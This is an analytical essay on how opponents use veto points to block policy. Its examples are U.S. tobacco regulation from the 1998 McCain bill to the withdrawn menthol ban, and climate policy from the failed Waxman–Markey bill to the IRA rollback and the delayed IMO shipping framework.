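The bill began as a national settlement between cigarette makers and the attorneys general of most states, who were suing the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the agreement, reached in June 1997, the companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from future lawsuits and from antitrust law, which only Congress could grant.

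Majority Leader Trent Lott asked McCain, who chaired the Commerce Committee, to write the necessary bill. The committee approved it 19 to 1, but it was much harsher than the deal. It would have cost the companies about $516 billion over 25 years, according to Time's *Up in Smoke*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* reported that it included a cigarette tax of $1.10 a pack and replaced immunity from lawsuits with an $8 billion limit on the companies' annual payouts. (Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* gives $6.5 billion.) The bill also gave the FDA power over the contents of cigarettes, including nicotine, and penalized companies if teenage smoking did not fall fast enough.

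Some of the 1998 bill's advertising limits depended on the tobacco companies' consent. The bill banned human and cartoon images and allowed little more than black text on a white background, and these limits raised free-speech problems. Its sponsors wanted the companies to accept the limits in a signed protocol, and any company that challenged them in court would lose its protection from large payouts. But the companies abandoned the bill, and senators later removed that protection, so the sponsors had little left to offer. Senator Slade Gorton, an opponent, argued in the floor debate transcribed in Roll Call's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998) that the restrictions were unconstitutional without an agreement.

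The companies said the bill would bankrupt them and ran advertisements that called it a massive tax increase. Time put the cost of the campaign at $40 million and the Christian Science Monitor at $50 million. McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million (Congressional Record, 1998). Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted a stronger bill, added up the industry's lobbying disclosures for the first half of 1998 in *Big Tobacco Lobbying Costs $81,000 Per Member of Congress* (1998) and got $43.3 million, 174 percent more than a year earlier. It counted 192 tobacco lobbyists, about one for every three members of Congress.

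The companies spent about $83 million on the campaign, using the lowest estimate for advertising. The bill would have cost them an average of $20.6 billion a year, so the campaign cost as much as a day and a half of payments. That comparison overstates what the companies stood to lose, because smokers would have covered much of the cost through higher prices. Senator Kent Conrad, who supported the bill, put the loss in industry profits at $4 billion, about 2 percent of which would have covered the campaign. Health groups also ran advertisements, but CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reported that the industry's campaign overwhelmed theirs.

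Advertising alone probably would not have stopped the bill. In the spring Lott thought passing some kind of bill was the least bad option, because Democrats would otherwise accuse Republicans of protecting their largest corporate donor. Mitch McConnell, a senator from tobacco-growing Kentucky, advised him to do so. On June 9 conservatives passed around a poll in which voters rejected the bill by 57 to 34 percent. The tobacco industry had paid for part of the poll, and Time described its questions as slanted against the bill. McConnell then told Lott that defending tobacco would help in some close Senate races and that the industry had promised to run advertisements for Republicans who were criticized for killing the bill. In the vote-buying model, a promise like this counts as payment because it offered senators some protection against the political damage of voting no.

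Opponents also objected to the bill on its merits. Senator Phil Gramm said that the tax would fall on blue-collar Americans and pay for a large expansion of government. His first claim had some basis, because poorer Americans smoke more than richer ones.

To attract Republican votes, supporters had accepted Republican amendments that added a tax cut for married couples and money to fight illegal drugs. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1998) shows that a motion to end debate still received just 43 votes on June 11. Another on June 17 received 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 required. California Healthline's *TOBACCO* reported that only two Democrats voted no, one each from the tobacco states of Kentucky and Virginia. Supporters then needed 60 votes to set aside a budget objection but got 53, and the bill went back to committee. Opponents now cited the added provisions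 as evidence that the bill was bloated. Democratic Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that Republicans had "loaded up the bill and then found reason to vote against it."

The filibuster stopped the bill in the Senate, where 57 votes would have been enough under simple majority rule. We can't tell whether the bill would otherwise have become law. It might still have failed in the House, where Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted to avoid a fight with his party's core voters and planned a narrower bill without a tax increase. Lott also called the final Senate vote knowing that McCain lacked 60 votes, so some senators could vote yes without expecting the bill to pass.

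### The states' lawsuits

On the day of the vote, Gorton predicted that the states would go ahead themselves if Congress rejected the bill. They did so in November 1998. *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a page by the National Association of Attorneys General, counts 52 state and territory attorneys general who signed with the four largest tobacco companies. More than 45 companies eventually joined. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas are not part of the agreement because they had already settled on their own.

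The companies agreed to pay the states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and $1.5 billion for an anti-smoking campaign, according to the California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*. They also agreed to open secret internal documents and disband trade groups that the attorneys general accused of hiding research. Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement* lists further restrictions, including bans on tobacco billboards and cartoon advertising, and limits on event sponsorship and some kinds of lobbying. In exchange, the states dropped their claims.

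| | 1997 deal | McCain bill | 1998 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368 billion | $516 billion | $206 billion |
| FDA regulation of tobacco | Yes | Yes, with wider powers | No |
| Legal protection for companies | Limits on future lawsuits | Yearly limit on payouts, later removed | End of the states' claims |
| Needed an act of Congress | Yes | Yes | No |

Lawsuits had fewer veto points than the bill. An attorney general can usually sue without a vote of the legislature, and no committee chair can shelve the case. A judge can dismiss it, but the companies would have needed dismissals or victories in dozens of states to be safe, whereas they could stop the bill at any one veto point.

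Lawsuits also differed from legislation in their default outcome, because a case moves toward trial if the parties do nothing. The companies therefore could not win by waiting, and each trial risked a large verdict and the release of damaging documents.

The companies still had to agree to any settlement, so they could veto its terms. The states were also limited to terms that didn't need a statute. A speaker quoted in the American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* said that going much further might have required legislative approval. The settlement therefore left out FDA regulation and cost the companies less than half as much as the McCain bill would have. It also left them plenty of ways to sell cigarettes. In 1999, its first full year, cigarette makers raised their spending on advertising and promotion by 22.3 percent to a record $8.24 billion, according to Federal Trade Commission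 figures cited in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Statement*.

### The FDA in the Supreme Court

The FDA had meanwhile tried to regulate tobacco without waiting for a new law. For decades it had said it had no authority over cigarettes. In 1996 it reversed itself, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it, and used its existing powers to restrict sales and advertising to minors. An agency that already has the necessary authority avoids every veto point in Congress. The cigarette companies sued, and it was up to the courts to decide whether the FDA had that authority.

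The tobacco companies won five to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that if cigarettes fell under the food and drug law, the FDA would have to ban them, because that law does not allow unsafe devices on the market. Congress clearly did not want a ban, since over 35 years it had passed a series of laws on warning labels and advertising that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

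O'Connor also pointed out that Congress had rejected proposals to give the FDA this authority. The companies thus benefited a second time from bills that had failed years earlier. Opponents who block a bill may create evidence that a court will later use against an agency that tries to do what the bill would have done.

### Why Philip Morris changed sides

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, had fought the FDA to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000, a month before the Court ruled, it announced that it wanted FDA regulation. Public health groups and the company then spent years negotiating a bill.

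Philip Morris had several reasons to want FDA regulation. Limits on advertising protect the leading brand, since smaller brands have fewer ways to attract its customers. Requiring FDA approval for new products hinders newcomers more than companies whose products are already on the shelves. A large company can spread the cost of testing and paperwork over more cigarettes. FDA oversight might also improve the reputation of a company that courts and newspapers had spent a decade accusing of deceit. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before the bill passed, argued that regulation would help Philip Morris and harm the agency. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that the company's competitors opposed the bill because they thought it would entrench the market leader.

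The bill also ruled out the outcomes cigarette makers feared most. It barred the FDA from banning cigarettes altogether or reducing their nicotine to zero. It prohibited candy and fruit flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol, the only flavor with a large market. By accepting this bill, Philip Morris avoided the risk of a worse one later.

The bill took years to pass, even with the largest manufacturer in favor. The Senate approved a version in 2004 and the House approved one in July 2008, by 326 to 102, but neither passed the other chamber. The House passed the bill again in April 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The Senate passed it in June by 79 to 17, and President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act gave the FDA the authority that the McCain bill would have given it 11 years earlier.

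The split in the industry helped the bill and deprived the other companies of their best-funded ally. But Democrats had also gained the presidency and many seats in Congress, and the new administration strongly supported the bill. Without a comparable case in which the industry stayed united, nobody can say how many of the 79 votes depended on Philip Morris.

### State laws against local smoking bans

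Cities and counties adopted many of the first strict limits on smoking in restaurants and workplaces. A city council may have only one real veto point, its own vote. A company that opposes such limits across a state may have to fight in dozens of cities at once. The industry therefore asked state legislatures for preemption, a ban on local rules stricter than the state's. Legislators sometimes paired preemption with a weak statewide smoking law, which let them say they had acted.

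The companies had to get such a law passed only once per state, and the legislature's veto points then protected it. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of the industry's political activity, describes this as foreclosing later legislation. According to the study, companies prefer to defeat a proposal, try to delay or weaken it if they can't, and also work to make future rules harder to introduce.

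More than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s, and 23 still had it in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, so the laws were durable but not permanent. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* compared states as of the end of 2001, when no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law and only local governments offered full protection. States with preemption had fewer local smoking ordinances and a smaller share of indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces. Preemption may not explain all of the workplace difference, because states with a strong tobacco lobby or many smokers are more likely to pass preemption and less likely to restrict smoking anyway.

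Preemption's larger effect may be on state law. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that states have often adopted tobacco rules after a critical mass of their communities had done so. If no city can go first, legislators can't see the rule working nearby, and there are no shop owners under a local rule to ask that it cover their competitors too. The article adds that preemption can help public health when it guarantees a minimum level of protection everywhere.

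### A petition that delayed a law for two years

In August 2020 California banned shops and vending machines from selling most flavored tobacco, including menthol cigarettes. The bill, SB 793, cleared every veto point in the legislature with only one member voting against it, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2021.

California has one more veto point. Opponents of a new law can demand a referendum if they collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 623,212 in this case. Once a referendum qualifies, the law is suspended until the public votes (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022). The tobacco companies' campaign filed its signatures in time, and the state agreed to delay the ban before officials had finished checking them. The next statewide general election was in November 2022.

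GrowSF, a San Francisco political group, put the cost of collecting the signatures at $13.7 million. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Tobacco Referendum Built on Lies is Desperate Attempt* put it at $21 million. That estimate may include money not yet spent, since it is close to the $21.2 million that Ballotpedia reported the referendum campaign had raised by then. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris provided nearly all of the money.

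Tax revenue gives a rough idea of the sales at stake. GrowSF expected the ban to cost the state about $100 million a year in tobacco taxes. California taxes cigarettes at $2.87 a pack, so if the lost sales were all cigarettes, the ban would have eliminated sales of about 35 million packs a year. At an assumed price of $8 a pack, those sales were worth about $280 million a year, or $550 million over the whole delay. A $13.7 million petition cost about 2.5 percent of the $550 million. Taxes and shops take much of the price, but even if the manufacturers kept only a third, they spent about 7 cents to protect each dollar of their revenue.

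The companies lost the vote, with about 63 percent of voters upholding the ban, after former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had given its supporters $45.5 million, according to The Downey Patriot's *Voters approve banning sale of most flavored tobacco products*. Opponents had raised $23.2 million in total and argued that the ban would hurt small businesses, reduce tax revenue and lead to needless encounters with the police. According to an update to Vaping360's *California Flavor Ban Will Go on Hold Until Nov 2022* (2020), Reynolds sued the day after the election, but the Supreme Court refused to intervene and the ban took effect on December 21, 2022.

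A company can therefore profit from a referendum it expects to lose. The price of a petition depends mainly on the number of signatures, while the value of a delay grows with the size of the market, so this method especially appeals to large industries. The ban's supporters had already won in the legislature, but they had to pay for a second, more expensive campaign to keep the ban.

### The federal menthol rule

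The 2009 act exempted menthol from its ban on flavored cigarettes but let the FDA restrict it later. The agency studied menthol for years and concluded that its cooling effect makes smoking easier to start and harder to quit. In April 2022 the FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes and flavored cigars.

The FDA sent the final version of its menthol ban to the White House in October 2023. Before an agency can publish a major rule, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it and meets with anyone who asks. Dozens of meetings followed with opponents, including civil rights advocates, business owners and people from law enforcement, according to Tobacco Reporter's *New Administration Withdraws FDA's Menthol Ban Bid* (2025). The industry predicted that a ban would create a large illegal market. Other opponents feared it would lead to more police stops of Black smokers,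 who are especially likely to smoke menthols. Civil rights groups were on both sides, and in April 2024 some joined medical organizations in suing the FDA for missing its own deadline.

President Biden left office without approving the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it on January 21, 2025. The notice gave no reasons, as Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025) pointed out. A ban would probably have cost cigarette companies billions of dollars in annual revenue, according to Reuters' *Trump administration withdraws FDA plan to ban menthol cigarettes* (2025).

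A Reynolds subsidiary had been the largest corporate donor to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Network for Public Health Law's *Three Federal Tobacco Regulatory Measures Up for Change in 2025* (2025) infers that the donation influenced the rule's withdrawal. The donation may have had some influence, but it can't explain why a Democratic White House held the rule back for 15 months during an election campaign. Republican administrations have also tended to regulate tobacco less strictly, so the withdrawal might have happened without the donation.

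Congress never voted on the menthol rule, and no court ruled on it. Everyone who could stop it worked for the president, first one and then his successor, and could stop it by not signing. An agency rule is therefore easier to pass than a statute when the president wants it and easier to block when he doesn't. Menthol cigarettes remain legal under federal law, though California's ban covers them.

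### A treaty that limits lobbying

Governments have also tried to reduce the industry's access to the officials who make tobacco policy. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, was the first public health treaty negotiated under the organization. Article 5.3 requires member governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines that members adopted unanimously in 2008, officials should deal with the industry only when "strictly necessary" to regulate it.

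If officials follow this advice, companies lose many of the private meetings, partnerships and donations they might use to stop a proposal early. However, the treaty sets no penalty for governments that ignore the article, and the duty applies only "in accordance with national law". The United States signed the treaty in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate, where ratification would require two-thirds of the votes.

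Most governments have done only part of what the guidelines recommend. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, a 2017 assessment, found that they had carried out 16 percent of the recommendations. In 2021, 73 percent of members reported taking at least some measures, but they were assessing themselves, and the figure had barely changed from the previous round. *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, a 2018 review, found no country that had fully implemented the article and called industry interference the largest barrier to the treaty as a whole. Companies also used trade and investment agreements, which the guidelines did not cover, to challenge plain packaging in Australia and larger health warnings in Uruguay.

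The evidence that Article 5.3 works is suggestive at best. Assunta and Dorotheo (2015), in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, scored seven Southeast Asian countries and found that governments with more unnecessary contact with the industry also had more industry influence on policy. But the same correspondents reported both the contact and the influence, and seven countries are too few to rule out other explanations. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites Britain as a success because it has some of the world's strictest tobacco policies and follows Article 5.3 more closely than most countries. Governments that already want strict tobacco policies are also more willing to keep the industry at a distance, so it's hard to tell which caused the other. The paper also reports that companies increasingly work through front groups and approach ministries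 outside health, whose staff may never have heard of Article 5.3.

The latest edition of that index, now worldwide, covers 100 countries from April 2023 to March 2025. The Global Tobacco Index (2025) reports that industry interference is getting worse and that no country has escaped it. The executive summary, STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), also lists 34 countries that improved by being more open about meetings with the industry, refusing joint projects with it or adopting procedures for contact. Anti-tobacco groups compile the index and have an interest in showing that the problem is serious, though they score each country on published evidence.

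Enforcement seems to be the main weakness. Interviews that the WHO (2026) published in March describe Article 5.3 as fragile wherever campaigners have to enforce it themselves. In Nigeria they face legal harassment and threats to their safety. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 of the 19 Indian states that had adopted Article 5.3 policies by 2023 and described implementation as still far from what it should be.

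## Climate: the failure of the 2009 cap-and-trade bill and what passed instead

In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, the first bill limiting greenhouse gas emissions across the economy to pass either chamber of Congress. The Senate never voted on it. Unlike the McCain tobacco bill, the climate bill had large companies on both sides, and its sponsors had spent months negotiating terms that industry could accept. After it failed, supporters of climate policy turned to agency rules, subsidies and an international agreement on shipping, each of which has different veto points.

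### Permits and the House vote

The bill, better known as Waxman–Markey after the two Democrats who wrote it, centered on a cap-and-trade system. The government would set a yearly limit on emissions, issue permits adding up to that limit, and require companies to hold a permit for every ton they emitted. A company that could cut its emissions cheaply would do so and sell its spare permits to one that couldn't.

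The cap would have started in 2012 and eventually covered 85 percent of emissions, according to Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (2014). Covered emissions would have had to fall below their 2005 level by 17 percent by 2020, 42 percent by 2030 and 83 percent by 2050. The bill would also have required the country to meet 20 percent of its electricity demand through renewable sources and efficiency gains by 2020, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*.

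To win votes, the sponsors proposed giving many of the permits away. Companies would have received 60 percent of all permits free over the life of the policy, and manufacturers that used a lot of energy and faced foreign competition would have had a special allocation. Much of this bargaining began in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), where corporate chief executives and leaders of large environmental groups worked out a blueprint before the bill existed.

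Even so, 44 Democrats voted no. Eight Republicans voted yes, and without them the bill would have lost by 211 to 220.

### Looking for 60 senators

The Senate had already voted on weaker climate bills three times, and each had fallen well short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. They received 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, according to political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013). Supporters said at least six absent senators would have joined them in 2008, but even six more votes would have left them short.

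Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats in 2009, counting two independents, but that was not enough for this bill. Senators from states that produced coal and oil or burned a lot of coal were always likely to vote no, whatever their party, as ten Democrats had in 2003. If ten of the 59 Democrats who remained by early 2010 had done the same, supporters would have needed 11 of the 41 Republicans. Moderate Republicans were therefore the pivotal legislators, and opponents could concentrate their advertising and protests on a small group.

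In November 2009 Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, began writing a Senate version with the Democrat John Kerry and the independent Joe Lieberman. John McCain, who had sponsored the bills of 2003 and 2005, did not help this time. To attract other Republicans, Graham wanted more offshore oil drilling, and President Obama agreed to it on March 31, 2010. Three weeks later BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to The Week's *How Washington politics killed the climate bill*, Graham left the effort that same week, just before the three senators were due to unveil their bill, citing a dispute with Democratic leaders over immigration. Majority Leader Harry Reid gave up on the bill in July.

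Opponents never had to filibuster, because Reid could count the votes in advance. It is unclear how close the bill came to passing. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, the economist Kyle Meng writes that Democrats were "just a handful of votes" short, while Skocpol thinks no version had any chance of getting close to 60.

Budget reconciliation would have let the Senate pass cap-and-trade with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But in April 2009 the Senate voted 67 to 31 against using it for that purpose, with many Democrats among the 67. Some of them may have wanted to keep the 60-vote threshold to protect their states from a bill that their own leaders supported.

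Skocpol's explanation for the bill's failure emphasizes the organizations behind the health care and climate campaigns. Health reformers spent $47 million over two years on a network of unions and community groups across the states, which they used to press members of Congress at home. Climate groups put more money into negotiations with business and into advertising. They assumed that winning over companies would bring Republican votes, but it didn't. Many environmentalists blamed the recession or Obama's decision to put health care first. Skocpol rejects both explanations because the health care law passed in the same recession and the White House had helped round up votes for Waxman–Markey in the House.

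The comparison is suggestive, but the health bill was easier to pass. All 60 members of the Democratic caucus voted for it, so it needed no Republican votes. Its sponsors had also won over a likely opponent, the drug companies' trade association, which ran a $150 million advertising campaign for it, according to Washington Monthly. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) cautions against drawing too many lessons from the climate campaign's mistakes, since most bills fail anyway.

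### How far lobbying lowered the bill's chances

In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2019), Meng and a fellow economist, Ashwin Rode, tried to isolate the effect of corporate lobbying. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman–Markey, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. Disclosure forms show how much a company spent but not whether it expected to gain or lose from the bill, and public statements can be misleading, so Meng and Rode inferred each company's interest from financial markets.

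A betting website called Intrade offered a contract that paid $1 if a cap-and-trade system became law by the end of 2010. A price of 40 cents meant that traders on average thought passage had a 40 percent chance. Meng and Rode compared movements in this price with movements in each company's shares. When Graham joined the Senate effort, for example, the price rose by 5 cents. If a company's shares fell 0.5 percent more than the general market would explain, the implied loss from certain passage would be 20 times as large, or 10 percent of the company's value. Meng and Rode repeated this comparison over many trading days to estimate the effect on each company's value.

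Meng and Rode then matched these estimates to lobbying records and found that companies with more at stake spent more. General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the biggest spenders that expected to gain. Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford expected to lose (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*). Meng and Rode also built a model in which companies choose how much to spend on shifting the bill's chances in their favor. It implied that lobbying by expected losers was more effective than lobbying by expected winners, although the two groups spent comparable sums.

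The combined lobbying of both sides cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*. Earlier research valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion. Multiplying that by the 13-point drop gives about $60 billion, roughly 85 times what the companies spent on lobbying. Meng and Rode call this $60 billion the social cost of the lobbying.

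These figures also imply that the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without corporate lobbying. Lobbying raised this to 58 percent, so it accounts for a little over a fifth of the risk. Party divisions, regional interests and the 60-vote threshold account for much of the rest.

The estimate has several weak points. The betting market in Meng's 2014 paper, which developed the method, had only 143 traders, whose trades totaled $190,000. Meng found similar results after excluding the days when the two largest traders were active, which is reassuring but does not rule out errors. The contract's price also averaged only 24 cents, so the 42 percent figure presumably describes the bill's chances near their peak.

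The finding that companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain is less certain than the estimates of their gains and losses, because it depends on the model of how companies decide what to spend. Meng's earlier paper related lobbying to gains and losses in a simpler way and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Lobbying records also combine several issues on one form, and they omit the advertising and protests that senators faced in the summer of 2009.

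Meng and Rode suggest that those who stood to lose from the bill might have lobbied more effectively because they organized more easily, knew more about its consequences, or gained influence by lobbying on related issues. They could not tell from their data which of these explanations was right. A fourth possibility is that blocking the bill was easier than passing it, since opponents needed to hold only 41 senators.

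Meng and Rode advise sponsors to give free permits to the companies most likely to fight the bill. This need not weaken the limit on emissions, because the total number of permits stays the same. Investors seem to have noticed which companies would get them. Waxman–Markey reserved some free permits for industries that spent more than 5 percent of the value of their output on energy, and Meng found that the bill's expected effect on companies just above that line was about 6 percentage points better than on those just below. But the government can't raise money for households by selling permits it gives to opponents, and companies may exaggerate their opposition to get more. Meng and Rode acknowledge that targeted permits could also be unpopular. Skocpol's account gives another reason to doubt the approach, because USCAP had already offered business generous terms without gaining the Republican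 senators it needed.

### Rules under the Clean Air Act

Obama then turned to a law Congress had already passed, the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the act, and in 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally concluded that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles. In 2015 the EPA used another part of the act to issue the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power plants' carbon emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. It set a target for each state, on the assumption that utilities would replace some coal power with gas, wind and solar.

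More than two dozen states and many companies sued to block the Clean Power Plan. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended it by five votes to four, before any lower court had ruled on whether it was legal. The plan never took effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. Meng notes that the repeal was easier because Congress had never written the plan into law.

The legal dispute continued after the plan ended. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA could not base its limits on shifting electricity production from coal to other sources. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. He also noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected cap-and-trade, citing Waxman–Markey as an example. As in the tobacco case of 2000, a bill that opponents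 had blocked in Congress later helped them defeat an agency in court.

Blocking the plan affected the law more than it affected emissions. Cheap gas and renewable power brought the industry's emissions below the 2030 target by 2019 without a federal requirement. But the ruling limits what every later administration can do with the same statute.

The Biden administration tried again in 2024 with standards that relied mainly on carbon-capture equipment at each plant. The EPA repealed them on September 14, 2026, and said the repeal would save more than $300 billion (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). It also proposed removing all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power plants, arguing that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize them. States, cities and health groups have sued over the repeal.

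The EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February 2026. Within days, opponents challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, and dozens more joined them. Chemnick (2026) reports in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups objected in June to the agency's repeal procedure. By mid-August the court had set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site skeptical of climate policy.

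The challengers themselves have asked for some of the delay. On July 29, about 20 states, several large cities and national environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. They argued that the agency had replaced that analysis after the public comment period had closed. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), the blogger Francis Menton, who supports the rescission, suggests another motive, which is that a slow case might leave the decision to a new administration in 2029.

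Both sides face a trade-off. While the case is pending, the rescission remains in force and the challengers go without vehicle standards. But a quick Supreme Court ruling that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no such authority would give the administration a lasting rescission, because a later president could not restore the finding without Congress.

### Subsidies instead of limits

In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which History News Network described as the country's first comprehensive climate law. Democrats used reconciliation, so they needed only their 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Reconciliation allowed the law's tax credits and spending, but a cap on emissions would probably have violated the Byrd rule.

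Democrats now held only 50 Senate seats and could not pass a climate bill without Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat with ties to the coal industry. In December 2021 he had ended a larger package, Build Back Better, by announcing his opposition, as the Sierra Club's *It's Now or Never for Congress to Pass a Climate Bill* recounts. The version he accepted the following July increased tax credits for carbon capture, which oil companies and coal plants could use, and barred the government from leasing offshore areas for wind farms unless it had recently offered large areas for oil and gas.

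The act also paid other likely opponents. Utilities got credits for nuclear plants and for new wind and solar farms, carmakers' customers got up to $7,500 toward an electric car, and manufacturers got a payment for each battery or solar panel they made in the United States. Taxpayers in general bore the cost, and few had enough at stake to lobby against the act. A charge on methane leaks from oil and gas operations was one of the few parts that imposed a loss on a particular industry.

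Supporters hoped that the recipients would defend the law, especially since companies announced most of their new factories in districts that Republicans represented. That hope was tested in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and wrote a budget law that extended the 2017 tax cuts. Because they also used reconciliation, the filibuster did not protect the credits, and the Senate passed the budget law by 51 to 50.

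| Provision of the 2022 act | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric car credits | Ended them after September 2025 |
| Credits for rooftop solar and home efficiency | Ended them after December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power credits | Limited them to projects begun by July 4, 2026, or in service by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen credit | Moved the deadline to start construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
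| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Kept them at full value for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese suppliers |
| Carbon capture credit | Kept it and raised the rate for carbon used to extract oil |
| Clean fuel credit, used by biofuel producers | Extended it by two years, to the end of 2029 |
| Methane charge | Postponed it to 2034 |

Olson's theory explains part of this pattern. Car buyers and homeowners, who are numerous and unorganized, lost their credits first, while oil companies, nuclear operators and biofuel producers, who are few and well organized, kept or improved theirs. The oil industry also escaped the methane charge for at least nine years. But wind and solar developers, who are also organized and have billions of dollars invested in Republican states, lost most of what they had. President Trump and many Republicans disliked wind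 and solar power and favored oil and nuclear power, which explains the table about as well as lobbying does.

The developers won some time. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve energy credits, and a few senators later secured the 12-month window for starting wind and solar projects. Yet almost all of the 21 voted for the final bill. To save the credits, they would have had to defeat a bill that also contained the tax cuts, and taxes would have risen in 2026 if it failed. Beneficiaries can defend a program more easily when opponents try to repeal it alone than when the repeal is part of a bill that the program's potential defenders are unwilling to block.

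### The postponed vote on shipping

The US Senate can also block treaties, because ratification requires a two-thirds vote. Negotiators worked around this in the 2015 Paris Agreement by making countries' emissions targets voluntary. According to History News Network, the American delegation had to change a "shall" to a "should" at the last minute to keep the agreement out of the Senate.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, can make binding rules by amending a treaty already in force. Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO's members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It limited emissions per unit of energy a ship uses, and owners who exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units". The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.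 The framework still needed adoption by two-thirds of the treaty members voting. After adoption, opponents would have had to act to stop it, because it would have taken effect automatically unless a third of the members, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage, objected.

The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition when members met to adopt it in October 2025. They objected to a global carbon price, which the Trump administration called a tax on Americans, and the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. If the same 106 countries had split the same way on adoption, supporters would have been 22 votes short of two-thirds. Adjournment let governments avoid rejecting a plan that many of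 them had approved six months earlier, so it probably won votes from some that would not have voted against adoption.

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework survived another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers, according to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. Members met again in London in December, but the IMO did not reconvene the adjourned session or vote on adoption. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out later, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, said in its statement on the meeting, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without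 the Certainty It Needs* (2026), that most countries still supported the core of the framework.

Members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes. The outline replaces the framework's two levels of emissions targets with a single level that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the targets themselves undecided. Companies could also comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects, on which they might earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. That idea came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

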